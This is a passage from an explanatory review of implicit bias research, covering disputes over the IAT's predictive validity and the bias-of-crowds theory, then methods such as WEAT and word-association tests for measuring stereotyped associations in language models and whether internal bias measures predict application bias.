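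One possible answer is that the IAT helps predict behavior that people do not control well. The 2026 adversarial collaboration, *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, found some support for this. Indirect tests predicted discrimination somewhat better among people with weaker executive function (the ability to direct attention and restrain impulses) and among those less motivated to control prejudice. However, Kurdi and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis found that the controllability of the behavior explained little.

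Project Implicit researchers, in a passage that Replication Index quotes, also argue that the test measures more than what people already report, because many people are surprised by their results. But a noisy test will surprise people too, since someone with no preference can easily get a score that the website used to label moderate.

The adversarial collaboration has revived the argument. After correction for error, its implicit and explicit factors correlated at only 0.41, which suggests two fairly separate attitudes. In Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025), Schimmack objects that the implicit factor consisted mostly of two very similar tests, the standard IAT and the single-category IAT, and that the collaborators assumed these had nothing in common except the attitude. He compares the tests to two thermometers left in the sun. They agree with each other better than with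 a thermometer in the shade, but they are not more accurate.

The behavioral results partly support this objection. If the IAT measured racial attitudes much better than the other implicit tests, it should also predict discrimination better. But its correlations with the four behavioral tasks (0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11) were similar to those of the affect misattribution procedure (0.06, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.12), in which people judge unfamiliar symbols after glimpsing a face. When Schimmack assumed that the two tests were equally valid, the correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes rose from 0.41 to 0.74. The confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 0.92, so his analysis still allows for a difference between implicit and explicit attitudes.

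Implicit tests also may not all measure the same attitude. Laukenmann and Calanchini (2025) compared a race IAT with two tasks about racial threat, one in which people identify weapons and one in which they decide whether to shoot. They used a model to separate racial bias from other influences on performance. The bias estimates from the two threat tasks correlated moderately with each other, but neither correlated with the IAT.

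Better prediction cannot settle the question, because a second measure can improve predictions even when both measure the same attitude. Feraco (2025) shows this with a simulation in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes*. He simulated 1,000 people, each with one attitude that influenced their behavior and their scores on two measures. The "explicit" measure was more accurate than the "implicit" one, and both were related to behavior only through the attitude. When he used both to predict behavior, the coefficients were 0.19 and 0.10, both statistically significant. Each measure corrected some of the other's errors, just as weighing yourself on two bathroom scales is more accurate than using one.

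Feraco then reanalyzed the collaboration's data with a general attitude factor added, and the implicit tests no longer made a statistically significant contribution of their own. This is weaker evidence than the simulation because his model places the general factor above only two specific factors and uses all three to predict behavior. With that structure, the data alone cannot determine how much each factor contributes.

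The simulation implies that a test can improve prediction without measuring a distinct attitude. People who use the IAT only to predict discrimination therefore do not need to resolve the dispute, but they would need to resolve it before telling people that they have hidden biases.

### When do small effects matter?

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argued in 2015 that weak correlations can matter a great deal when a bias affects many people at once or the same person repeatedly.

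Their example of the first is a large city police department whose officers have all taken a race IAT. They assumed that the scores correlate with racial profiling at 0.148, the 2013 meta-analysis's estimate for race. To estimate how much profiling varies, they used a 1999 report on New York. Across 76 precincts, the share of Black residents stopped by police had exceeded the share of White residents by 38.2 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 38.4. They then compared two imaginary forces, one in which every officer scored one standard deviation above the average and one in which every officer scored one standard deviation below it. In the lower-scoring force, the gap between Black and White stops would be smaller by 9,976 stops a year, or 5.7 percent of all stops. With the 2009 correlation of 0.236, it would be smaller by 15,908 stops.

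These numbers depend on generous assumptions. Real departments have both high and low scorers. Compared with a force of average officers, the low-scoring force would reduce the gap by only half as much, or about 5,000 stops. The standard deviation also describes precincts, which differ in crime, housing and police deployment as well as in their officers' attitudes. Individual officers may vary more or less than precincts do. Most of the studies behind the 0.148 correlation took place in laboratories.

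The calculation also doesn't show what would happen if a department lowered its officers' scores. Schimmack makes the general point that a test score does not cause behavior, and that both may reflect a person's prejudice. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek compare their case to a trial in which aspirin reduced heart attacks among male doctors from 2.16 to 1.27 percent, a correlation of only 0.035. But that trial assigned doctors to aspirin at random, so the researchers knew that aspirin had made the difference. The IAT correlations come from studies that measured people without intervening.

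To model repeated bias, they calculate that someone with a probability p of getting through one evaluation unharmed has a probability pᵏ of getting through k of them. Suppose that p is 0.99 for the majority and 0.98 for a minority. For a single evaluation, the correlation between group and outcome is only 0.041. But after five evaluations, the share of the minority that has never had a bad result is 4.7 percentage points lower than the majority's. After 25, the shares are about 60 and 78 percent, a gap of 17.4 points.

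They also cite the "four-fifths rule" that US courts have used. If a protected group gets a favorable outcome less than 80 percent as often as another group, a court can treat this as a sign of illegal discrimination. When the groups are equal in size and half of all people succeed, this 80 percent threshold corresponds to a correlation of 0.111. In two Swedish hiring experiments, the correlations between ethnicity and the employer's response were 0.113 and 0.181, and applicants with Arab-Muslim names succeeded only 67 and 59 percent as often as others, respectively.

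These cases show that a small correlation between a person's group and what happens to them can reflect serious discrimination. The IAT meta-analyses instead estimate the correlation between a decision maker's test score and how they treat others. That correlation can be zero even when everyone discriminates, as it was for the five imaginary models that all favored men. So we can't use the harm associated with a correlation of 0.041 between group and outcome to judge the harm associated with a correlation of 0.10 between score and behavior.

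The 2013 team replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that these thought experiments rest on "untested and arguably untenable assumptions" and that how much the effects matter to society is unknown. Psychologists have since had a similar argument about small effects in general. *Not all effects are indispensable* warns against considering only the mechanisms that make an effect grow, because others can shrink it. In hiring, for instance, a second interviewer might overrule a biased first one. Primbs and colleagues (2022) add that anyone who calls a small effect consequential should supply evidence, or at least reasoning that others could prove wrong.

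The formula for repeated bias assumes that every evaluation has the same odds, whatever happened before. But a bad first review may make the next one worse, and Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek cite research on how early advantages lead to further ones. A bad review may also lead an employee to appeal or change managers. The true total could therefore be larger or smaller than the formula's, so evidence is needed to estimate it.

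In an election, a small bias could affect millions of people. Replication Index's *The (lacking) predictive validity of the race IAT* describes a study by Greenwald and others of 1,057 people before the 2008 US presidential election. Race IAT scores correlated at 0.17 with intending to vote for John McCain over Barack Obama. Once the analysis included political orientation and explicit racial attitudes, the IAT's coefficient was 0.00. A smaller study of the 2012 election found no significant correlation even without these controls. Racial bias could still have influenced voting intentions in 2008, because racial attitudes may have shaped people's politics. But given the coefficient of 0.00, nobody could convert the 0.17 correlation into a number of votes lost to implicit bias.

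Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek are right that a correlation of 0.10 does not mean the harm is small. Gawronski (2019) similarly concludes that the criticisms so far do not show that implicit bias is irrelevant to discrimination. To estimate the harm, researchers would need data on real decisions, including how differently high and low scorers treat the groups in question.

### People or places?

Some psychologists think the IAT predicts poorly because researchers have used it to study individuals, when it is better suited to studying places. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) defend this theory, which they proposed in 2017, in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*. They argue that a person's score changes from one occasion to the next because it depends partly on which ideas their surroundings bring to mind, and that the average score of many people in a place reveals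 how biased that place is. The name "bias of crowds" comes from the wisdom of crowds, in which the average of many poor guesses can be very accurate.

Their best evidence comes from a study on 18 college campuses. When students took an implicit test twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.25, but the campus averages correlated at 0.72. Average scores for cities, counties and states also correlate with racial disparities in health, school discipline and police use of force. In Payne's slides for the National Academies, *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism*, implicit bias today correlates with the proportion of the population enslaved in 1860, at 0.37 across counties and 0.64 across states.

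Connor and Evers (2020) argue in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* that implicit bias is an attribute of individuals that tests measure badly, and that averaging only removes the noise. Suppose differences between counties account for 2 percent of the variance in individual scores. The average of 1,000 residents in each county would still have a reliability of about 0.95 (0.02 / [0.02 + 0.98/1,000]), because the other 98 percent mostly cancels out. Researchers could rank the counties accurately, even though they could barely predict a person's score from their county.

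Connor and Evers illustrated the problem by arguing that, by Payne and colleagues' reasoning, implicit bias would be mainly a feature of days of the week. On the Project Implicit website, average implicit bias was highest on Sundays and lowest on Fridays. The daily averages had a retest correlation of 0.95 and correlated at 0.86 with average explicit bias. Yet the day of the week explained only about 0.01 percent of the variance in individual scores, while a person's own earlier score explained about 6 percent.

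Payne and colleagues replied that this was not absurd, because if discrimination across the country were slightly more common on Sundays and the daily averages predicted it, that would be worth knowing. They also argued that Connor and Evers had restated their theory, since both sides believe that people and places differ and that averaging reduces error. When Payne and colleagues had shuffled students at random among the 18 campuses, the stability of the averages fell to the level of individual scores. Averaging alone therefore had not produced the stability, and the campuses must really have differed.

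Psychologists still disagree about why average bias differed between campuses. More biased people may have gathered on some campuses, or something about those campuses may have made people more biased. When Connor and Evers removed the highest scorers from high-bias campuses and the lowest scorers from low-bias ones, the averages became less stable, so they concluded that the stability had come from individuals. Payne and colleagues answered that surroundings can also produce stable individual scores. A student who walks past a Confederate monument every day might score a little higher on every test, and removing that student would remove part of the monument's effect.

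People who move could provide a better test. Schimmack cites a study that followed more than 3,000 medical students for six years, from their first year of medical school to their second year of hospital training. Many of them presumably moved to a new city in that time. Their first and last race IAT scores correlated at 0.40, no lower than scores taken at shorter intervals in the study. This suggests that part of a person's score persists when they move, although that part may reflect skill at the task as well as an attitude.

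Strong regional correlations do not show that the IAT predicts what individuals do. The research on police shootings uses the average scores of residents, who are mostly not the officers who fired. A region's history could also have raised both its residents' scores and its racial disparities without the scores causing the disparities. Payne and colleagues compare the regional averages to radioactive decay, in which physicists can predict how much of a sample will decay but not which atom will decay next. Similarly, they write, a city's average score could help forecast its racial disparity in police shootings but could not identify the officer who will fire.

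## How are implicit associations measured in language models?

A language model learns from text by many people, so its word associations are more like a city's average IAT score than one person's. Researchers first looked for these associations in the numbers that programs use to represent words. With chatbots, they mostly prompt the model to pair each word in a list with one of two names. Most models pair them in stereotyped ways, and newer models do not clearly score lower. It is less clear what the scores measure, because a model that pairs "salary" with Ben is under no time pressure, unlike a person taking the IAT, and may just be picking the answer that best fits the task.

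### Distances between words

A *word embedding* is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that represents a word. A program reads a large body of text and adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. We can picture each list as an arrow, or vector, and measure the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96, because each arrow is 5 units long.

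In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues published the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses cosines where the IAT uses response times. For a gender–career WEAT, the researcher first calculates a difference, s, for each career or family word:

s = average cosine with men's names − average cosine with women's names

A positive s means that the word is closer to the men's names. The score for the whole test is:

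WEAT = (average s of career words − average s of family words) / SD of s across all the words

Here is an invented example with two words in each category:

| Word | Average cosine with men's names | Average cosine with women's names | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| salary | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| office | 0.24 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| children | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| wedding | 0.22 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

The career words average 0.04 and the family words −0.04, a difference of 0.08. The standard deviation of the four values of s is about 0.083, so the WEAT score is 0.08/0.083, or 0.96. "Office" and "children" lean slightly against the stereotype, but "salary" and "wedding" outweigh them. The D score also divides a difference by a measure of spread, but it uses the spread of one person's responses rather than the spread between words, so a WEAT score of 0.96 does not mean a stronger bias than a D score of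 0.38.

Caliskan and colleagues tested for ten associations that had already been studied in people, mostly with the IAT, and took their word lists from those studies. Some of the associations were harmless, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, and others concerned race, gender and age. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) reports that Caliskan and colleagues found all ten in the embeddings. A later version of the test, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, places each word in a bland sentence such as "This is a ___" and compares vectors for whole sentences.

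### From vectors to prompts

Running a WEAT requires the vectors, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that closed models don't give researchers access to them. Even open models have no single vector for "office" to test, because a modern language model computes a new vector for a word in every context and at every layer. Developers also train chat models to avoid offensive answers, and the vectors may not show how that training has changed what a model writes.

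An alternative is to use the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next or missing words. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) describes tests in which a model fills the gap in a neutral sentence. For example, a model might complete "___ is a nurse" with "she" at a probability of 0.6 and "he" at 0.2, a ratio of 3 to 1. That alone doesn't show an association with nursing, because the model might prefer "she" in any such sentence. But if the probabilities for "___ is a surgeon" are 0.2 for "she" and 0.4 for "he", the ratio falls to 1 to 2, so changing the occupation has changed the odds by a factor of six. Developers of closed models often withhold these probabilities too, in which case a researcher can repeat the question many times and count the answers.

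### The Word Association Test

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced a test that needs only a model's written answers. They had found little bias in GPT-4 with existing methods. For example, on 98 percent of questions that deliberately left out the information needed to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly answered that it could not tell.

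Their Word Association Test borrows its materials from human IATs. The prompt gives the model two words that stand for groups, such as *Julia* and *Ben*, and a shuffled list of words drawn equally from two categories, such as family and career. The model has to write one of the two names after each word. The prompt does not mention gender or ask for an opinion. For this example, the published formula is:

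bias = (Julia's family words / all Julia's words) + (Ben's career words / all Ben's words) − 1

The score is 1 if the model assigns every family word to Julia and every career word to Ben, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it assigns each name an even mix of the two.

Bai and colleagues reproduce one of GPT-4's answers to the gender–science version. GPT-4 paired *girl* with English, humanities, music, arts, literature, biology and chemistry, and *boy* with physics, astronomy, engineering, math, geology, philosophy and history. Five of the seven humanities words went with *girl* and five of the seven science words with *boy*, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

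The formula divides by the number of words that each name receives. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, divide by the number of words in each category instead. The two methods agree on GPT-4's answer because *girl* and *boy* received seven words each. They can differ a lot when one name receives more. Suppose a model sorts seven family words and seven career words, and gives Ben everything except "wedding":

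- Dividing by each name's words: 1/1 + 7/13 − 1 = 0.54
- Dividing by each category's words: 1/7 + 7/7 − 1 = 0.14

The lower score is more sensible, since the model has barely distinguished family from career. In a worked example, Bai and colleagues divide by category and get 0.29, whereas their printed formula would give 0.35. Scores from different papers may therefore not be strictly comparable.

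### What the association scores show

Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and reported bias on 19 of them. The count depends on the analysis. In the supplement's main results table, which used one wording of the prompt, 15 stereotypes have an average clearly above zero. On sexual orientation, the models favored gay people, contrary to the stereotype.

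The results for race depend heavily on how the prompt refers to the groups. When the models matched the words "black" and "white" with pleasant and unpleasant words, the average score was 0.71. When they matched typically Black and White family names with similar words, it was −0.03. The tests with Hispanic and Asian names also averaged about zero. "Black" and "white" have many uses unrelated to people, some of them positive or negative, so the high score may partly reflect ordinary English. A model that screens résumés usually sees names, which makes the low scores more relevant to hiring. Tests with names did show gender bias, averaging 0.36 for career and family and 0.26 for power.

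The wording of the prompt can change the score even when the groups stay the same. On Arab and Muslim names, GPT-4 scored −1, the most counter-stereotyped result possible, in every run with the main prompt. With two other wordings, it averaged 0.21 and 0.12. Either GPT-4 was extremely sensitive to the wording, or there was an error in processing its answers.

Larger models usually scored higher. Across all the stereotypes, the version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 0.03, the 13-billion version 0.13 and the 70-billion version 0.25. GPT-4 averaged 0.39 and Claude 3 Opus 0.41. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models can represent more complex associations, and that developers' training may have erased some of these from smaller models. Small models may also be worse at the task. A model that pairs words and names almost at random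 will score close to zero, so a low score from a weak model is poor evidence that it is unbiased.

Apsel and Jones gave the test to newer models, using 15 stereotypes on which the earlier models had shown bias. Averaging Bai and colleagues' published scores for the same 15 stereotypes gives a rough comparison. The newer scores are for models without step-by-step reasoning.

| Developer | Bai and colleagues | Apsel and Jones |
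|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4: 0.55 | GPT-4.1: 0.41 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus: 0.58 | Claude Opus 4.1: 0.59 |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B: 0.34 | Llama 3.3 70B: 0.46 |

One score fell, one barely changed and one rose, so there is no sign of a general decline. Choosing stereotypes on which the old models scored high should, if anything, make the new models look better.

Other researchers have applied the test to new groups and languages. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used it on seven models in English and Spanish. In both languages, the models mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender".

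*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models. Straattaal ("street language") is a way of speaking Dutch that borrows words from several languages, such as *doekoe* ("money") from the Surinamese language Sranan. The models had to pair 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents with two names, one typical of people with a migration background. A score of 1 meant that a model paired all the Straattaal words with that name and all the standard words with the other. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, while the smaller Qwen3-30B scored 0.05. When the prompt named the two ways of speaking and the ethnic backgrounds, scores rose by 0.36 on average.

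A high score here need not indicate prejudice. Straattaal developed among young people in cities with many migrants, so a model that links it with migrants has learned a fact about Dutch society. Similarly, a model may link nursing with women because most nurses are women. Since the prompt gives no other information, the stereotyped guess may be the best available. Bai and colleagues do not think a model should necessarily score zero, because a model with no knowledge of stereotypes could not recognize them in text.

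To check what the test measures, Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with WEAT-style scores from two embedding models that OpenAI makes available. The correlation was 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 when they averaged the prompts for each stereotype. The two sets of scores mostly match on which stereotypes are strong, but only loosely on individual prompts. GPT-4's vectors are private, so some of the mismatch may come from comparing different models.

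### Errors and reasoning as a substitute for response time

The Word Association Test has no right answers. Two other tests for language models have a sorting rule, as the IAT does.

Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, measure implicit associations by counting errors. In their test, a model sees a word such as *salary* and chooses between two pairs of labels. In the congruent condition, the pairs are "Male + Career" and "Female + Family". In the incongruent condition, they are "Female + Career" and "Male + Family". For *salary*, the correct answer in both conditions is the pair that includes "Career". The score is the share of correct answers in the congruent condition minus the share in the incongruent one. They analyze refusals separately so that declining to answer doesn't make a model look biased,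 but refusals and other invalid answers were rare.

| Model | Gender–career | Gender–science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.086 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

For Claude Sonnet 4, the gender–career result amounts to about seven extra errors in 80 words. The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent interval from 0.026 to 0.173. GPT-5 made almost no errors in either condition, so the test could not detect any association it might have. A person who sorted every word correctly could still show a bias on the IAT by taking longer in one condition, but this test measures only errors. Cohen and Kincaid therefore warn against treating a score near zero as proof of neutrality.

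Lee and Lai use the length of a model's reasoning instead. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers count this text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Lee and Lai list the names and words in each category, give the model a rule, such as to always put men under "career" and women under "family", and ask where "Steve" belongs. In other prompts, they reverse the rule. If the model uses more tokens to put Steve under "family" than under "career", they treat the extra tokens as a counterpart to a person's slower response.

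They ran ten such tests, based on the ten associations in the 2017 WEAT study, and phrased the question in 20 ways. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53 percent more tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of the ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller effects in eight tests. Two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B, mostly followed the same pattern.

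Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite on race and gender. On the gender–career test, it used about 67 more tokens when the rule fitted the stereotype. But it behaved like the other models on flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, and young and old people. In its reasoning, Claude often discussed whether the task involved bias, and it mentioned the IAT by name in 16 percent of its answers. Lee and Lai think its safety training is the likely cause. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude mentioned the IAT far more often when the rule went against the stereotype, which is also when it reasoned less.

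Refusals, nearly all of which came on the race tests, differed in a similar way. Most of o3-mini's refusals were of rules that reversed the stereotype, while most of Claude's were of rules that fitted it. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main analysis.

Token counts resemble response times more than word pairings do, because they measure something about how the model reaches an answer. The analogy is loose, though, since people taking the IAT have to answer quickly, while these models had no such instruction. A model's extra tokens may also contain evidence of their cause, such as a discussion of whether the request is offensive, whereas a person's delay reveals little about why it happened. A longer answer can come from a strong association, from caution about a sensitive subject, or from checking an unusual instruction. The tests do not separate these causes, which could affect a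 model's later decisions in different ways.

### Can models and people take the same test?

None of these scores is on the same scale as a person's D score. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) allows a direct comparison by using a task that both people and models can do, which is to respond to a cue word with associated words. The method joins cues and responses into a network and simulates how activation spreads from one word to the next. In a simple version, if half of the responses to "woman" are "mother" and a third of the responses to "mother" are "home", then one-sixth of the activation that starts at "woman" reaches "home" in two steps. Researchers can compare this with the amount that reaches "home" from "man", in a network built from people's responses or from a model's. Abramski and colleagues found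 both similarities and differences between people and models. The calculation is the same for both, but a model's responses could still have different causes from a person's.

Oldenhof and colleagues instead gave the Word Association Test to people. Forty Dutch speakers sorted six Straattaal words and six standard ones between two names, in four versions of the task. Their average score was 0.84, within the range of the highest-scoring models. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, participants gave every Straattaal word to the name with a migration background and every standard word to the other. Oldenhof and colleagues infer that many participants had noticed the two categories and deliberately applied a rule rather than reacting automatically. They conclude that, for people, this version of the test works more like an indirect questionnaire than an IAT.

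Models may use the same strategy. A list that is half family words and half career words is easy to sort by category when the choices are a man's name and a woman's name. Better models should identify the categories more often, which might be another reason they score higher. But the models in the study were less consistent than people across words and prompts, so a single rule can't explain all their answers.

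### What does "implicit" mean for a model?

Researchers use the word "implicit" in different ways. Lin and Li define implicit bias as "subtle, unconscious, and automatic" and apply the term to language models. Bai and colleagues use the word only to mean that a bias is measured indirectly, as Greenwald and colleagues' 2021 guidelines recommend for people, and they caution against comparing their scores directly with the IAT. The tests support only this narrower sense, because a model's written answer shows which words it pairs but not whether it could have paired them differently.

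Morehouse and colleagues doubt that the contrast between implicit and explicit bias applies to language models, for two reasons. First, people's implicit associations may reflect their surroundings, as in the bias-of-crowds theory, while their explicit ones are more personal. A language model answers both kinds of question using what it learned from the writing of huge numbers of people. Second, people have less control over their responses on an IAT than on a questionnaire. A model may have just as much control over a list of word pairs as over a statement of opinion, because developers can train it to change either one. Morehouse and colleagues prefer to distinguish between direct and indirect tests, according to how obvious a test's purpose is.

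GPT-4's behavior fits this account. It overwhelmingly disagrees that women are bad at managing people, yet it tends to pair management with the name Ben. Developers may have trained it on blatant statements about women and not on lists of words. That explanation is simpler than a hidden attitude that conflicts with a sincere belief, which the same answers might suggest in a person.

The Straattaal study also suggests that direct and indirect tests of models measure much the same associations. Across the seven models and three sets of instructions, Word Association Test scores correlated at 0.58 with the models' direct ratings of how strongly they linked each way of speaking with a migration background. Among people, the correlation between the IAT and the same kind of rating was only 0.19. But the correlation for models comes from only 21 combinations of model and instructions, and part of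 it may reflect differences in how much the models know about Straattaal.

The best evidence for using the word "implicit" comes from embeddings. *Echoes of Culture* (Charlesworth and Cunningham, 2024) compared English speakers' attitudes to many topics with the embeddings of those topics. The embeddings were strongly related to attitudes on implicit measures but not to the explicit attitudes people reported, even though people choose their words. The relationship with implicit attitudes also held in 200 years of English books and in most of 53 other languages. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) predicted people's implicit attitudes more accurately from language data than from their explicit attitudes.

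These studies show that associations in text resemble people's quick reactions. They support WEAT as a measure of associations in a culture, but they are weaker evidence about chatbots, which are trained further after learning from text. That training may have changed only some of their answers.

If Morehouse and colleagues are right, the argument that implicit tests help predict poorly controlled behavior does not apply to language models. An indirect test might still predict decisions that developers have overlooked, because developers have probably overlooked the test's word lists too. If so, the test should predict decisions less well in areas such as hiring, where developers have more reason to intervene. Morehouse and colleagues expect results in such areas to vary more from model to model, since each company trains its models differently.

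## Did measures taken inside a model predict bias in applications built on it?

Measures taken inside a model mostly did not predict bias in applications built on it, unless researchers built the internal test from the same words or sentences as the application's test. From 2020 on, several teams compared *intrinsic* measures of bias, which come from a model's vectors or word probabilities, with *extrinsic* measures, which come from a task the model performs. The systems they studied were primitive by today's standards. For a single job, such as flagging abusive tweets, developers either trained a separate program that took fixed word vectors as its input, or *fine-tuned* a small language model, which means training it further. The results from before 2025 are therefore mainly of historical interest to chatbot users, but they show under what conditions a test of associations is predictive.

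### Changing the vectors

By 2020, researchers were treating a lower WEAT score as evidence of a fairer system, a use its inventors had not tested. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) counted 34 conference papers since the start of that year that used WEAT or its sentence version. They knew of no research confirming that less bias in the vectors meant less bias in the applications.

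To find out, the researchers needed many sets of vectors with different WEAT scores. They made some by editing the text before training. Deleting some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens the link between women and housekeeping, and deleting some like "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthens it. They made others by editing the finished vectors, pushing "she" and "housekeeper" apart or pulling them together. After each change, they recalculated WEAT, trained an application on the new vectors and measured its bias. They trained hundreds of models, using two standard kinds of vectors, word2vec and fastText.

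One application was coreference resolution, which means working out who a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" is the physician. A biased system makes more mistakes when the pronoun is "she". The WinoBias test measures this with pairs of sentences about 40 occupations. The other applications detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. A system was biased if it worked better on tweets aimed at one group than on tweets aimed at another.

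WEAT predicted bias in English coreference moderately well with word2vec vectors, but not at all with fastText vectors. In Spanish hate speech detection, WEAT had no overall relationship with bias, whether the hate speech was against women or migrants. There was no overall relationship in English either, but the direction depended on how Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had changed the WEAT scores. Higher scores went with a larger gap in the share of hateful tweets that the system caught when they had edited the vectors, but with a smaller gap when they had edited the text.

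Even the unedited vectors gave conflicting results. With fastText, the hate speech detector's precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for those aimed at women. With word2vec, trained on the same tweets, precision was 4 points lower for tweets aimed at men.

### From word vectors to language models

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, ran a similar comparison on 19 small language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They used one internal measure based on distances between vectors, like WEAT, and another based on the probabilities a model gave to words that could fill a gap. For each model, they calculated how much the scores on each measure differed between groups, and how unevenly an application built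 on the model treated those groups. The applications detected toxic comments, detected hate speech or continued a piece of text.

The correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, with little pattern. For example, the probability measure correlated with bias in hate speech detection at 0.73 for race and −0.38 for religion. Some of this scatter is due to small samples. Only 12 of the models were suitable for writing text, and a correlation across 12 models has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. With so many values near or below zero, a strong and general relationship is unlikely, but a modest one could easily have gone undetected.

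Cao and colleagues also showed that an application's bias score can depend heavily on its settings. They had GPT-2 continue five prompts 100 times each. When they raised the temperature (the randomness of word choice) from 0.5 to 1, the share of negative continuations rose from 4.6 to 15.6 percent. They kept such settings fixed when comparing models. But a model whose negativity depends this much on temperature has no single level of negativity for an internal test to predict.

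Some internal measures predicted bias in applications better than others. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned five models to guess people's occupations from short biographies, and measured how much more accurate each model was for one gender than the other. One variant of WEAT correlated strongly with this gap. CrowS-Pairs, which checks whether a model finds stereotyped sentences more probable than similar ones without the stereotype, correlated less strongly. With only five models, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so these results are weak evidence about which measure to choose.

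Delobelle and colleagues' evidence on reliability is more useful. They put the same words into two supposedly neutral sentences, "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", and the two sets of bias scores had a slight negative correlation when a single vector represented the whole sentence. Scores based on the word's own vector were more stable. A test whose scores are unrelated after a trivial change of wording cannot predict behavior consistently, whatever associations the model has.

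Fine-tuning is another likely reason for the weak results, since a model that learns a new task from thousands of labeled examples can also learn new biases from them. *Debiasing isn't enough!* measured the models again after fine-tuning, but this didn't settle whether fine-tuning was the reason.

That 2022 paper tested seven original models and 21 versions altered to reduce bias, and the correlations remained weak and inconsistent. But *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing* (2024) found that, across eight models, internal measures predicted bias better when the models learned a task from examples in the prompt than when developers fine-tuned them, which changes more of the original model.

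### Using the application's own words

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) suspected that the 2020 study had compared two different biases. One of its WEAT tests measured whether math words were closer to men and arts words to women, while WinoBias tests stereotypes about occupations, such as physician and secretary. Word vectors could easily contain one of these stereotypes without the other.

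They made 45 sets of word vectors with varying amounts of bias and calculated WEAT using the occupations and pronouns from WinoBias. These scores correlated with bias in coreference at 0.83 to 0.91, for both word2vec and fastText. With the standard WEAT word lists, the correlations were between −0.22 and 0.11.

The contrast is less clear than it seems because Katô and Miyao changed the vectors as well as the test. For each word list, they had edited the vectors using an expanded version of that list. In the successful comparison, they had moved "she" toward or away from words like "secretary", and the change showed up in both WEAT and the application. In the other comparison, they had mostly moved words like "math" and "poetry", which may have left the occupations almost where they were. The experiment shows that WEAT can detect large, deliberate changes to the words an application uses.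 It is weaker evidence that WEAT could rank vectors whose biases differ for ordinary reasons, such as their training text.

Matching the words produced only weak correlations for hate speech, from −0.23 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao chose words typical of hateful tweets, of harmless tweets and of tweets associated with each group. They suggest that WinoBias is unusually similar to WEAT because the system only has to link a pronoun to one of two occupations, whereas a hate speech detector has to judge a whole tweet, which can contain a hateful word without being hateful. They could not confirm this explanation.

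Even for coreference, systems built on word vectors with a WEAT score of zero scored about 10 points higher on stereotyped sentences than on counter-stereotyped ones. A developer who used WEAT to decide when to stop removing bias would have stopped too early.

Cao and colleagues had tried something similar with language models. They replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in their WEAT-like measure with non-toxic and toxic words, mostly to match applications concerned with toxicity. The table shows the correlations before and after the change.

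| Application | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| Detecting hate speech | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |

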